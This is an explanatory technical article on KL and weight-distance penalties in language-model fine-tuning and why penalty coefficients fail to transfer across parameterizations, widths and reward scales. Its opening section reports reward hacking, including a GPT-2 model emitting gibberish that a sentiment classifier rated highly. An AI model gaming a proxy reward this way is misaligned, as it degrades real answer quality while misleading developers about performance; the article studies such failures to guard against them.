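# Making alignment regularizers invariant to how a model is parameterized

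## Penalties, coefficients and ways of writing down the same model

An alignment regularizer is a term in a training objective that penalizes a model for moving away from a trusted earlier version of itself, or from behaviour its developers want to keep. Developers use these terms when they train language models to follow instructions or to answer in ways people prefer. The penalty coefficient sets the strength of the penalty, and developers mostly find a good value by trial. That value often fails on the next model, which is a problem when every trial means training a large network. A neural network's weights are a long list of numbers that together compute a function. Part of the difficulty is that many different lists compute exactly the same function. If the penalty depends on the list, the same coefficient sets a different strength for each one.

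### Fine-tuning and the reasons for a penalty

A language model takes in text and gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on other data or towards another goal. The model before fine-tuning is the reference model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several answers to the same prompt, and a second network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they will pick. Developers then fine-tune the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the answer quality that developers want.

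Training against a proxy can end in reward hacking, where the score rises while the answers get worse. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) gave an early and rather extreme example in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive tone, and in one test they took the reward from a classifier trained to recognize positive Amazon reviews. Without a penalty, the model continued quite different passages with the same gibberish, including the words "These These These sound flowed instantly". The classifier rated this text 99.97% positive. Less extreme cases are common. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how true quality falls as the proxy reward rises, especially when the reward model has learned from few human comparisons. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning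 from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) considers the problem unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is itself a learned model.

A penalty on distance from the reference model limits the damage. Ziegler and colleagues wanted it to keep the model's text within the range where the reward model's scores were still valid. They also relied on it to keep the text varied, coherent and on topic, qualities their human raters were not scoring.

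The other reason for a penalty is to limit forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities or behaviour when a model learns something new. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 8,000 factual questions it could already answer and 8,000 it could not. During training, the model's accuracy on other facts it had known beforehand peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new ones. When the researchers left out the unfamiliar facts, accuracy held steady, so the new facts caused the drop, not fine-tuning itself. A penalty on changes in the model's output probabilities reduced the drop to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts.

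Both uses share one general form. Training looks for the weights θ that maximize

J(θ) − β · D(θ, θ₀),

where J is whatever the training is for (in RLHF, the average proxy reward), θ₀ stands for the weights of the reference model, D is some measure of the distance between the two models, and β is the penalty coefficient. Where training minimizes a loss instead of maximizing a reward, the penalty carries a plus sign. By convention the coefficient is β when D compares outputs and λ when D compares weights.

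The coefficient β sets how much extra reward is needed to justify each additional unit of distance. With β = 0.1, one more unit is worthwhile only if it brings at least 0.1 more reward. The effect of a given β therefore depends on the units of D. If D shrinks by a factor of a hundred and β stays the same, the penalty for the same change to the model becomes a hundred times smaller.

The simplest choice of D is the squared distance between the new and old weights, which is the sum of their squared differences. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) gives the training rule as θ ← θ + ηλ(θ₀ − θ), where η is the learning rate, the size of a training step. Each step moves every weight a fraction ηλ of the way back to its pretrained value. Weight decay, a standard part of network training, follows the same rule with zero in place of θ₀. The two are easy to confuse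 and can work against each other, since weight decay moves the model away from the reference model.

Lambert reports that many makers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty. Those models train on problems whose answers a program can check, so the reward is harder to game, and the developers want the model to explore further from its starting point. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) names GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples of models trained without the penalty. The penalty is still standard where the reward comes from human preferences, and most implementations use the same distance.

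### KL divergence

That distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

with the sum running over every outcome x. It is zero when P and Q agree and positive otherwise. (Strictly it is no distance, because swapping P and Q changes the result, but the name has stuck.)

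Take a prompt with two possible answers, yes and no. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. After fine-tuning, the model gives yes 0.9 and no 0.1. Then

KL(fine-tuned || reference) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368.

With β = 0.1 the penalty is about 0.037, so the change pays only if it raises the average reward by more than that.

RLHF usually penalizes this quantity, the reverse KL, which puts the fine-tuned model first. The forward KL puts the reference model first, and in the example it is 0.511. The gap between them widens if fine-tuning nearly eliminates an answer, for example by lowering the probability of "no" to 0.001. The reverse KL then rises only to 0.685, and it cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.693, however far the probability falls. The forward KL rises to 2.76 and has no upper limit. Reverse KL therefore gives a fairly small penalty for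 dropping outputs the reference model used to produce, and a large one for adding outputs it would almost never have produced. Kaplan and colleagues, who were concerned with the loss of old knowledge, used the forward KL.

Real answers run to hundreds of tokens, so there are too many possible answers to sum over. Instead, the training program samples answers from the current model and divides each one's probability under that model by its probability under the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted β times the logarithm of this ratio from the reward of each answer. In the example above, this lowers the reward for yes by 0.059 and raises the reward for no by 0.161. Over many samples, the average reduction approaches the penalty of 0.037.

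The formula for KL divergence doesn't include the weights, so two networks that give the same probabilities have a divergence of zero even if their weights differ. The formula doesn't specify which prompts to average over, and that choice matters. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) describes a toy experiment in which a small network learns one region of inputs and then trains on another. A KL penalty computed on the earlier data preserved the old predictions while the network fitted the new data.

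### Three meanings of "reparameterization"

Researchers use the words "parameterization" and "reparameterization" for at least three different things, and each asks something different of a penalty.

A change of coordinates alters how a model is written down without altering the model itself. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) gives two familiar cases: storing a variance as its logarithm, and storing a vector of weights as a length and a direction. Such a change can greatly affect a penalty. Moving a variance from 1 to 2 covers a squared distance of 1, as does moving it from 100 to 101. In natural logarithms, the squared distances are about 0.48 and 0.0001.

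Every way of measuring length in a space of weights uses a metric, a matrix G that assigns a small change d the squared length dᵀGd. Ordinary distance uses the identity matrix, which people leave out of their formulas and then forget to convert when they change coordinates. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the new coordinates with respect to the old, d becomes Jd, and the metric must become J⁻ᵀGJ⁻¹ to keep the length the same. For the variance s, the ordinary metric becomes s² in logarithmic coordinates, which exactly offsets the shrinkage of changes at large values. Kristiadi and colleagues stress that this works for any metric, including the ordinary one. Invariance under a change of coordinates therefore requires converting the metric consistently, but it gives no reason to prefer one distance over another.

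A symmetry keeps the coordinates fixed and changes the weights themselves. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, define it as a transformation of the weights that leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. One example is swapping two hidden units along with all their connections. Another occurs in attention, the component of a transformer (the architecture of current language models) that computes how much each token should draw on the others. Attention multiplies "queries" by "keys", each produced by its own matrix of weights. Multiplying every query weight by ten and dividing every key weight by ten leaves all the products unchanged. Zhao and colleagues show that any invertible matrix can replace the factor of ten, as long as the keys receive the matching inverse change.

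Tracking how the metric changes between parameterizations does not help with a symmetry, because the two equivalent settings lie in the same space under the same metric, and the ordinary distance between them is greater than zero. Kristiadi and colleagues leave symmetries outside their analysis for this reason. To be invariant under a symmetry, a penalty must take the same value whichever of the equivalent settings represents each model, and ordinary weight distance does not.

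The remaining meaning concerns a family of networks that differ in width n, the number of units in a layer. Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, uses "neural parametrization" for a rule that sets how the starting weights and the learning rate depend on n. A common rule draws the starting weights at random with variance 1/n and keeps the learning rate the same for every n.

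Strict invariance does not apply across widths, because a network of width 1,000 and one of width 10,000 generally compute different functions. The useful property is hyperparameter transfer, which means that a setting tuned on a small model also suits a larger one. Hayou makes this precise for the learning rate: transfer holds if the best learning rate approaches a constant above zero as the width n grows. A limit of zero would be useless as a guide, since a learning rate of zero means no training. Transfer across widths is separate from invariance under coordinates or symmetries, because a penalty may not depend on how the weights encode the function and still need a new coefficient at a new width.

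### One neuron, two sets of weights

The smallest network with a symmetry shows what goes wrong. Let

f(x) = v · relu(u · x),

where relu(z) is z when z is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying u by a positive number c multiplies the relu by c as well, and dividing v by c cancels it. The weights (u, v) and (cu, v/c) therefore compute the same function. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, use this neuron to show why ordinary distances between weights are a poor guide to distances between functions.

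If fine-tuning moves (u, v) from (1, 1) to (1, 1.2), the output for positive x goes from x to 1.2x. We can write the same two models with u ten times larger and v ten times smaller.

| | Original weights | Rescaled weights |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) |
| After fine-tuning | (1, 1.2) | (10, 0.12) |
| Change in output at x = 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Squared weight distance | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
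| Penalty with λ = 10 | 0.4 | 0.004 |

The function changes in the same way in both columns, but the same λ penalizes the change a hundred times less in the second. To restore the original penalty, a developer would have to raise λ from 10 to 1,000. Rescaling the other way, to (0.1, 10) and (0.1, 12), gives a squared distance of 4, so the penalty becomes a hundred times larger than the original. In general the squared distance is 0.04/c², which can take any positive value. Rescaling doesn't change a distance computed only from outputs.

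Ordinary weight distance also gives a positive penalty when the weights change but the function does not. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, yet the squared distance between them is 81.81. Gonon and colleagues point out that more extreme rescalings can make the distance arbitrarily large.

A weight-based distance need not behave like this. In the example, the product u·v goes from 1 to 1.2 in both columns. Gonon and colleagues build an invariant distance from such products, taken along every path from an input to an output. Their construction covers many kinds of ReLU network but not attention, so it does not apply to transformers as it stands.

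### Four answers

For language models, there are four main ways to handle a coefficient that does not carry over. The most direct is to penalize changes in the model's outputs, usually measured by KL divergence, instead of changes in its weights. The second is to keep the penalty on the weights but measure their changes with the Fisher metric, a matrix that converts a small change in weights into the resulting change in the output distribution. The third is to use a parameterization such as μP (maximal update parametrization), which scales starting weights and learning rates with width so that settings tuned on a small model suit a large one. The last is to set a KL budget, a limit on how far the model may move from the reference model, and adjust the coefficient until the model meets it.

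## Why a coefficient tuned on one model fails on another

A penalty coefficient is an amount of reward per unit of distance, so its value depends on the units of both. Rescaling the neuron's weights in the previous section changed the unit of distance, and λ had to rise a hundredfold to compensate. Changing the unit of reward also changes the coefficient needed. Even with both units fixed, one model may gain reward faster than another as it moves away from its reference model, and so need a different coefficient.

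### Units of distance

KL divergence has units too. Natural logarithms give nats and base-2 logarithms give bits. One bit is 0.693 nats, so a β of 0.1 per nat equals 0.069 per bit.

The right coefficient β also depends on how the penalty accounts for answer length. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells et al., 2025) notes that the KL divergence of a whole answer equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token. If the divergence is 0.02 nats at each token, the total for a 200-token answer is 4 nats. When the reward is given once for the whole answer, a training program that penalizes the average per token therefore needs a β 200 times larger than one that penalizes the total to apply the same penalty.

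This makes published distances hard to compare. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) trains language models towards a KL target of 0.03, and *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) uses a target of 6.0 nats. The numbers differ 200-fold, but the targets could be much closer if the first is measured per token and the second per answer, since 6 nats spread over a 200-token answer is 0.03 nats per token.

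Whether a distance counts as large also depends on which models are being compared. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) describes 0.1 bits per byte of text as a substantial change between two checkpoints saved 1,000 steps apart in pretraining, but a minor difference between two models of different types.

### The coefficient as a slope

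Let R(K) be the highest average reward a model can reach at a KL divergence of K from its reference model. Plotted against K, this is the trade-off curve. It normally rises steeply at first and then flattens. Training with a penalty looks for the K that maximizes

R(K) − β·K,

and the maximum lies where the slope of the curve equals β. Before that point, another nat of distance brings more than β in reward, so it is worth moving further. Beyond it, another nat brings less.

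Optimization theory calls this slope a Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best achievable result improves as a limit is relaxed. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual RLHF penalty as the multiplier form of a problem with a fixed limit on distance. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) proves that, for one kind of KL constraint, every limit tight enough to matter has a penalty weight that gives exactly the same solution. If the limit is so loose that the model would never reach it, the multiplier is zero.

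The yes-or-no prompt from the previous section shows how the slope determines where training stops. The reference model gives each answer a probability of 0.5. Let "yes" earn a reward of 1 and "no" a reward of 0. The best model for a given β multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is that answer's reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. Brown and colleagues derive this rule, and *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) reaches a solution of the same form using the Lagrange multiplier. With β = 0.455, the factor for "yes" is 9, so the probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1 and the KL divergence is the 0.368 nats found earlier. Raising the probability of "yes" from 0.89 to 0.90 adds 0.01 to the reward and about 0.0098 to the KL penalty. Raising it to 0.91 would add another 0.01 to the reward but about 0.0103 to the penalty, so training stops at 0.90.

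Repeating this for many values of β traces out the whole curve, as *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) points out. In real training runs, the curve is less smooth. Brown and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on summarization and on dialogue with a range of coefficients, and their plots of reward against KL divergence did not rise steadily. They attributed this to noise in training, so a few runs on a new model may not be enough to estimate the slope.

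The curve R(K) also shows only the proxy reward, so it doesn't show where the answers are actually best, which is where a developer wants to stop. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* makes a related objection to KL penalties in general, that training still maximizes a flawed reward, only in a smaller region. A good coefficient therefore depends on how far the model should go and how steep the proxy curve is there, and either can change with the model.

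### Two models, one invariant distance

Suppose the proxy reward grows as k·√K, which is roughly the growth researchers have observed in RLHF. The constant k says how steep the curve is. Writing d for √K, training maximizes

k·d − β·d².

The derivative, k − 2βd, is zero at d = k/(2β). The model therefore stops at

K = k²/(4β²).

| Steepness k | Coefficient β | KL divergence at the optimum | Proxy reward | Penalty |
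|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 4 nats | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 16 nats | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 nats | 4 | 2 |

A developer tunes the model with k = 1 and is happy with its answers at β = 0.25, which gives a distance of 4 nats. The same β moves the model with k = 2 four times as far, to 16 nats, and keeping that model at 4 nats takes a β of 0.5. The coefficient fails to carry over even though the weights don't appear in this calculation. Because k and β are squared, a coefficient that is too low by a factor of three gives a distance nine times too large.

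Suppose, as an idealized case, that the rewards of the reference model's answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The e^(r/β) rule then raises the average reward by σ²/β at a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²), which makes k equal to σ√2. A model whose answers vary more in quality therefore has a larger k, because training can gain more by favouring the better answers the model already gives. Real networks won't follow the e^(r/β) rule exactly, and networks of different sizes may deviate from it by different amounts.

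Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* that a fixed coefficient gives different KL divergences at different model sizes, so they held the divergence at 0.15 and let the coefficient vary. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compares models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. With a KL penalty, the largest model trained stably with only a small KL divergence, and the paper concludes that the effective KL budget varies with scale.

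### What an invariant distance can and cannot fix

Here, an invariant distance is one computed from a model's outputs, such as KL divergence. Using one removes some, but not all, of the reasons a coefficient tuned on one model fails on another.

| What differs | Why the old coefficient fails | Does an invariant distance fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling of the weights | The same change in function has a different weight distance | Yes |
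| Number of weights | The distance adds up more terms, or fewer | Yes |
| Layout of the layers | The same change is split up differently | Yes |
| Scale of the reward | The unit of reward changes | No |
| Steepness of the trade-off curve | Each unit of distance brings more reward, or less | No |
| Amount of data | The training goal pulls harder, or is more reliable | No |
| Length of training | The model stops at a different point on its way | No |

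The squared distance depends on the number of weights as well as their scale. When a square layer grows from 1,000 units to 2,000, its number of weights grows from one million to four million. If each weight moves by 0.001, the squared distance is 1 for the smaller layer and 4 for the larger one, regardless of how much the outputs change.

The parameterization matters even for the function f(x) = wx. Moving w from 1 to 1.2 gives a squared distance of 0.04. If two layers compute the same function as f(x) = a·b·x, with a = b, each factor moves only from 1 to about 1.095. The squared distance is then about 0.018, less than half as much for the same change in the function.

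Changing to an output distance fixes the measurement in all three cases, but a wider or deeper network may also learn differently and so have a steeper or flatter trade-off curve. β may therefore still need retuning after a switch to KL divergence, even if the penalty is correct.

### The scale of the reward

Multiply every reward by a constant c and leave β alone. The objective becomes

c·J − β·D = c·(J − (β/c)·D),

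which has the same best solution as the original reward with a coefficient of β/c. In the yes-or-no example, raising the reward for "yes" from 1 to 10 multiplies the exponent by ten. The odds of "yes" go from 9 to 1 to about 3.5 billion to 1. When reward grows as k·√K, a tenfold larger reward gives a hundredfold larger KL divergence. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect, because it doesn't change which answers are better or by how much.

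This is a practical problem because scores from a reward model have no natural unit. Two reward models can rank every answer identically even if one model's scores span a range ten times wider. The model with k = 2 in the table above might gain quality faster, or it might be the same model with its reward scores doubled. We cannot determine which from the KL divergence alone.

A common remedy is to normalize the rewards by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation s. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the division as changing the penalty's effective strength. For the objective used here, dividing the reward by s and keeping β is equivalent to keeping the original reward and replacing β with β·s. If s comes from the reference model's answers and stays fixed, the division also equalizes the steepness k across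 models in the bell-curve case, where k depends only on the spread.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation, so any constant multiplier cancels. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) describes an example from its own training code. A model that judges stories received a bonus for reaching the right verdict whichever story came first. The bonus doubled the reward of every correct answer in a group, so normalization removed it almost entirely, and the model had no separate incentive to be consistent.

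Dividing by the group's spread also makes the strength of the penalty vary from prompt to prompt. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the standard deviation is 0.5 on a prompt the model gets right half the time, but only about 0.1 on one it gets right 99% of the time. Relative to the raw reward, the same β is about five times weaker on the easier prompt, and it weakens as the model masters a task. *Trust-PCL* (2017), a method for simulated control tasks, had already concluded that the multiplier must be tuned to each environment and again during training, because the rewards change as the agent improves.

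*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that normalization and the penalty interact. They trained small language models on text puzzles and counted how many groups of attempts had to contain a success before a model learned a new move. A strong KL penalty (β = 1) alone raised this number by about half, as did dividing by the group's spread alone. With both, the number was about the same as with neither. This fits the algebra, because successes were rare, which made the spread s small, and a small s weakens the penalty. The algebra does not explain why dividing by the spread alone raised the number.

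### The amount of data and the length of training

Some training programs sum the loss over all examples, so λ must grow with the dataset to keep the same balance between the loss and the penalty. Going from 100 examples to 1,000, for instance, means raising λ from 10 to 100. Averaging the loss avoids this, but the best λ can still change, because a larger dataset is a better guide to the new task and leaves less reason to hold the model close to its old behaviour. *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (2024) describes searching for the penalty weight separately at each of four training set sizes, from 100 to 1,000 toxic prompts.

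The length of training matters because K = k²/(4β²) describes where a model finally settles. A short run may end long before that, in which case the distance is limited largely by the learning rate and the number of steps. A coefficient that seemed strong enough in a short run can therefore be too weak in a long one. In pretraining, *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) finds that the best settings for one number of training tokens need adjustment for another. Those experiments did not involve a reference model, but there is little reason to expect penalty coefficients to transfer more easily.

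Some developers periodically replace the reference model with the current model, which lowers the effective β. The first round multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/β). The second round starts from the result and multiplies by the same factor again, giving e^(2r/β), the same as a single round with β/2. After five rounds, a nominal β of 0.1 acts like 0.02. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tests this by keeping the original reference model and lowering the coefficient to β/i in round i. This schedule beat a fixed β but did not match the resets, so the equivalence is only approximate when rounds end before training has settled.

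The best coefficient may even change during a run. *LLMZero* (Fang, Zhu et al., 2026) used AI agents to monitor GRPO training and change its settings between stages. On a chemistry task, the best strategy the agents found raised the KL coefficient fivefold after the KL loss had jumped sixteenfold. Across four tasks, the coefficient mostly went up and down instead of following a steady schedule. The agents usually changed several settings at once, so it is hard to isolate the coefficient's effect.

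### Coefficients in published work

Two values of the penalty coefficient are common in GRPO training, and they differ by a factor of 40. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues cite 0.04 as a common choice, taken from DeepSeekMath, the project that introduced GRPO. The recommended settings for VeRL, a widely used training library, use 0.001. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses both, 0.04 for networks trained from scratch and 0.001 for fine-tuning a language model on school mathematics problems. Besides applying to different models, these two coefficients multiply different distances. The networks trained from scratch have no earlier model to stay close to, so the penalty measures their distance from the recent snapshot that generated their training data, and that snapshot keeps changing.

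Within one project, Raychev and colleagues used coefficients that were even further apart, 0.00003 for the models that judged stories and 0.02 by default for the models that wrote them. The story-writing models were trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), in which the coefficient β enters the loss differently. In a sweep of β from 0.1 down to 0.002, a separate judge rated the stories from the lowest value best, and the peak rating rose from 357 to 1,122. The KL divergence measured at those peaks rose about 15-fold, from 0.061 to 0.887, while the square-root formula would predict a 2,500-fold rise for this 50-fold cut in β. The short runs may partly explain the difference, and the formula fits DPO only loosely.

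Sweeps on other tasks differ even in whether a higher or lower β works better. In *From Evaluation to Optimisation* (2026), where a model learns to identify security weaknesses in Python code, lowering β from 0.04 to 0.02 cut the error score from 614 to 584. The researchers chose their settings on the test data, so the gain may be somewhat overstated. *Where to Look* (2026) reports the opposite result on a task where the model moves through a scene to reach a target viewpoint. The model scored 24.8 before reinforcement learning, 15.0 after training with β = 0.05, and 9.4 with β = 0.01. Optimizing the reward made the model worse at this task, and the stronger penalty only limited the drop in score.

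On mathematics problems with checkable answers, the coefficient seems to matter much less. *AGPO* (2026) tests coefficients of 0, 0.0005 and 0.001 on a seven-billion-parameter model and reports accuracies of 77.2%, 76.8% and 76.3%, respectively, on a standard set of competition problems. *iGRPO* (2026) reports only marginal gains from coefficients up to 0.001 and omits the penalty to keep the method simple. Both papers tested only a narrow range close to zero, so their results don't show the effect of a coefficient of 0.04.

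There is also some evidence that coefficients can carry over between models. In *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tuned GRPO on a small model and used the resulting settings on a larger one from the same family. They searched KL coefficients from 0.0005 to 0.005 together with the learning rate and other settings. On a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 75.9% with VeRL's recommended settings to 79.7%. Many of the usual causes of failure were absent, because the model family, the task and the correctness reward all stayed the same. The gain also came from the whole set of settings, so it can't be credited to the KL coefficient alone. Chen and colleagues report that small changes to the learning rate and the clipping ratio, which limits the size of each update, make a large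 difference.

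## The case for penalizing changes in what the model outputs

Alignment concerns what a model does. When someone asks a language model for medical advice, the text they receive is safe or dangerous regardless of the weights that produced it. A penalty meant to preserve good behaviour should therefore measure changes in behaviour, which for a language model means changes in the probabilities of its possible answers. Weight distance is a poor proxy for these changes because some rescalings of the weights can multiply it by a hundred without changing the outputs. A short proof shows that a distance between output distributions does not have this defect.

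### Proof of invariance

Write p(y | x; θ) for the probability that a model with weights θ gives answer y to prompt x. An output distance compares two models on each prompt and averages the results:

D(θ, θ₀) = average over x of d( p(· | x; θ), p(· | x; θ₀) ),

where d is any measure of distance between two probability distributions, and the dot stands for the full list of answers. A reparameterization T leaves the function unchanged, so p(y | x; T(θ)) = p(y | x; θ) for every x and y. Therefore

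D(T(θ), T(θ₀)) = average over x of d( p(· | x; T(θ)), p(· | x; T(θ₀)) )

= average over x of d( p(· | x; θ), p(· | x; θ₀) ) = D(θ, θ₀).

The argument assumes only that T preserves the function, so it covers changes of coordinates, rescaled neurons and swapped units. It also holds when T applies to only one of the two models. For example, the neuron settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) have an output distance of zero. The two models can have different architectures, as long as they assign probabilities to the same set of answers.

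All of this concerns the value of the penalty. The path that an optimizer takes through the weights can still depend on the encoding.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning researchers call a rule for choosing answers a policy. For a single prompt, write π(y) for the policy in training, π₀(y) for the reference model's policy and r(y) for the reward. With a reverse KL penalty, training maximizes

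Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ].

The previous section used the solution to this problem without deriving it. Lambert gives the derivation, which depends on one substitution. Define

π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β),

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β · ln( π*(y)/π₀(y) ) + β · ln Z. Putting this in place of r(y) cancels the π₀ terms, and the objective becomes

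β · ln Z − β · KL(π || π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. In the yes-or-no example with β = 0.455, Z is 5 and the best achievable value is 0.455 · ln 5, or about 0.73, which is the average reward of 0.9 minus a penalty of about 0.17.

The formula for π* doesn't contain the model's weights, so two teams that start from differently encoded copies of the same model, with the same reward and the same β, have the same target. The formula also explains why DPO doesn't need a separate reward model. For two answers to the same prompt, the ln Z terms cancel, so the difference in reward is β times the difference in their log probability ratios. DPO fits those ratios directly to people's choices between answers. Lambert notes that the best β for DPO still depends on the model and the data.

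A real network may be unable to represent π*. Training then minimizes the average KL(π || π*) over the policies the network can represent. Suppose half of all prompts give "yes" a reward of 1, the other half reward neither answer, and β is 0.455. A network that can distinguish the two kinds of prompt gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 on the first kind and 0.5 on the second, and its average KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.184 nats. A network too small to distinguish them must use one probability for both. The average reward for "yes" is then 0.5, so the best odds are e^(0.5/0.455), or 3 to 1, which gives a probability of 0.75 and a divergence of 0.131 nats.

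Re-encoding either network leaves these numbers unchanged, because the network can still compute the same set of functions. Replacing the small network with the larger one changes them. The same β and invariant distance can therefore lead to different amounts of change at different model sizes, even with the same reward and reference policy.

### What each distance penalizes

The proof holds for any d, so invariance is no reason to prefer KL divergence over other output distances. Two common alternatives are total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and the squared Hellinger distance, which is half the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities. The table compares them with the two KL divergences on prompts with two possible answers, where each change moves about 0.1 of probability from one answer to the other.

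| Change in one answer's probability | Total variation | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Squared Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| From 0.1 to 0.0001 | 0.10 | 0.105 | 0.596 | 0.048 |
| From 0.0001 to 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.596 | 0.105 | 0.048 |

Reverse KL is about 30 times larger when the model starts giving an answer it almost never gave before than when probability shifts between two common answers. Forward KL is just as large when an old answer nearly disappears. The Hellinger distance is the same in both cases. In the top row, the two KL divergences are almost equal and about four times the squared Hellinger distance, which is typical of small changes. Which distance best predicts forgetting is a separate, empirical question.

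Total variation is an awkward penalty because it rises by the same amount for every unit of probability moved. If "yes" has reward 1 and "no" has reward 0, training moves all the probability to "yes" when the penalty coefficient β is below 1, and none when β is above 1. KL divergence rises more with each further step towards "yes", so training can stop partway.

The reverse KL is also more convenient to estimate in reinforcement learning, because it is an average over answers from the model in training, which reinforcement learning already generates. Estimating the forward KL the same way requires answers from the reference model. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer can compute either one from the two models' probabilities for every possible next token at each position of a given text.

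### The choice of prompts and the count of tokens

The choice of prompts matters because two models can agree on every prompt used to compute the penalty and differ on others. Sampling many answers to a few prompts does not solve this. In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He (2026) bound the gap between the training objective estimated from samples and its true value over all prompts. Part of their bound shrinks only with the square root of the number of prompts, so halving that part takes four times as many prompts, however many answers are sampled for each.

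Tang and colleagues also analyse the common practice of clipping the logarithm of the probability ratio to a range from −τ to τ. Many programs do this because rare answers with extreme ratios can destabilize training. An answer whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.1 has a log ratio of 6.9, but with τ = 5 it counts as 5. Clipping therefore weakens the penalty on answers the model almost never gave before, which are the ones reverse KL is best at discouraging. Taking more samples does not reduce the resulting error.

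A developer must also decide whether to sum the divergence over a whole answer or average it per token. The previous section showed that the two choices need very different coefficients on one model. When models differ in answer length, each choice also biases the comparison between them in its own way.

| | 100-token answers | 400-token answers |
|---|---|---|
| Every token changes by 0.02 nats: total | 2 | 8 |
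| Every token changes by 0.02 nats: average | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| One token changes by 2 nats: total | 2 | 2 |
| One token changes by 2 nats: average | 0.02 | 0.005 |

Suppose one model's answers are four times as long as another's. If both make the same slight change of style, a penalty summed over the answer is four times as large for the wordier model, but if both change one crucial word, such as "don't" to "do", a penalty averaged over the answer is only a quarter as large for the wordier model. Lambert describes the same choice in preference training, where DPO sums log probabilities over an answer and a variant called SimPO averages them.

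Models can also differ in their tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Two models can give every text the same probability even though one splits a typical answer into 100 tokens and the other into 150. If fine-tuning changes both in the same way, by 3 nats per answer, the average per token is 0.03 nats for the first and 0.02 for the second, so the second needs a coefficient 1.5 times larger for the same penalty. The per-token average therefore depends on the tokenizer, though not on how the weights encode the function. The total for the whole answer depends on neither, provided each text can be split into tokens in only one way.

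### Penalties on hidden activations

Some researchers penalize changes in a network's activations, the values its hidden units compute on the way to an output. This penalty is not invariant to parameterization, although it looks like a measure of behaviour because it uses the network's response to real inputs.

In the neuron f(x) = v · relu(u · x), the hidden activation is relu(u · x). If fine-tuning moves (u, v) from (1, 1) to (1.2, 1), the activation at x = 1 goes from 1 to 1.2, and a penalty on its squared change is 0.04. The rescaled weights (10, 0.1) compute the same function as (1, 1), and moving them to (12, 0.1) changes that function in the same way. But the activation now goes from 10 to 12, so the penalty is 4, a hundred times larger. If fine-tuning changes only v, the output changes but the activation doesn't, and the penalty is zero.

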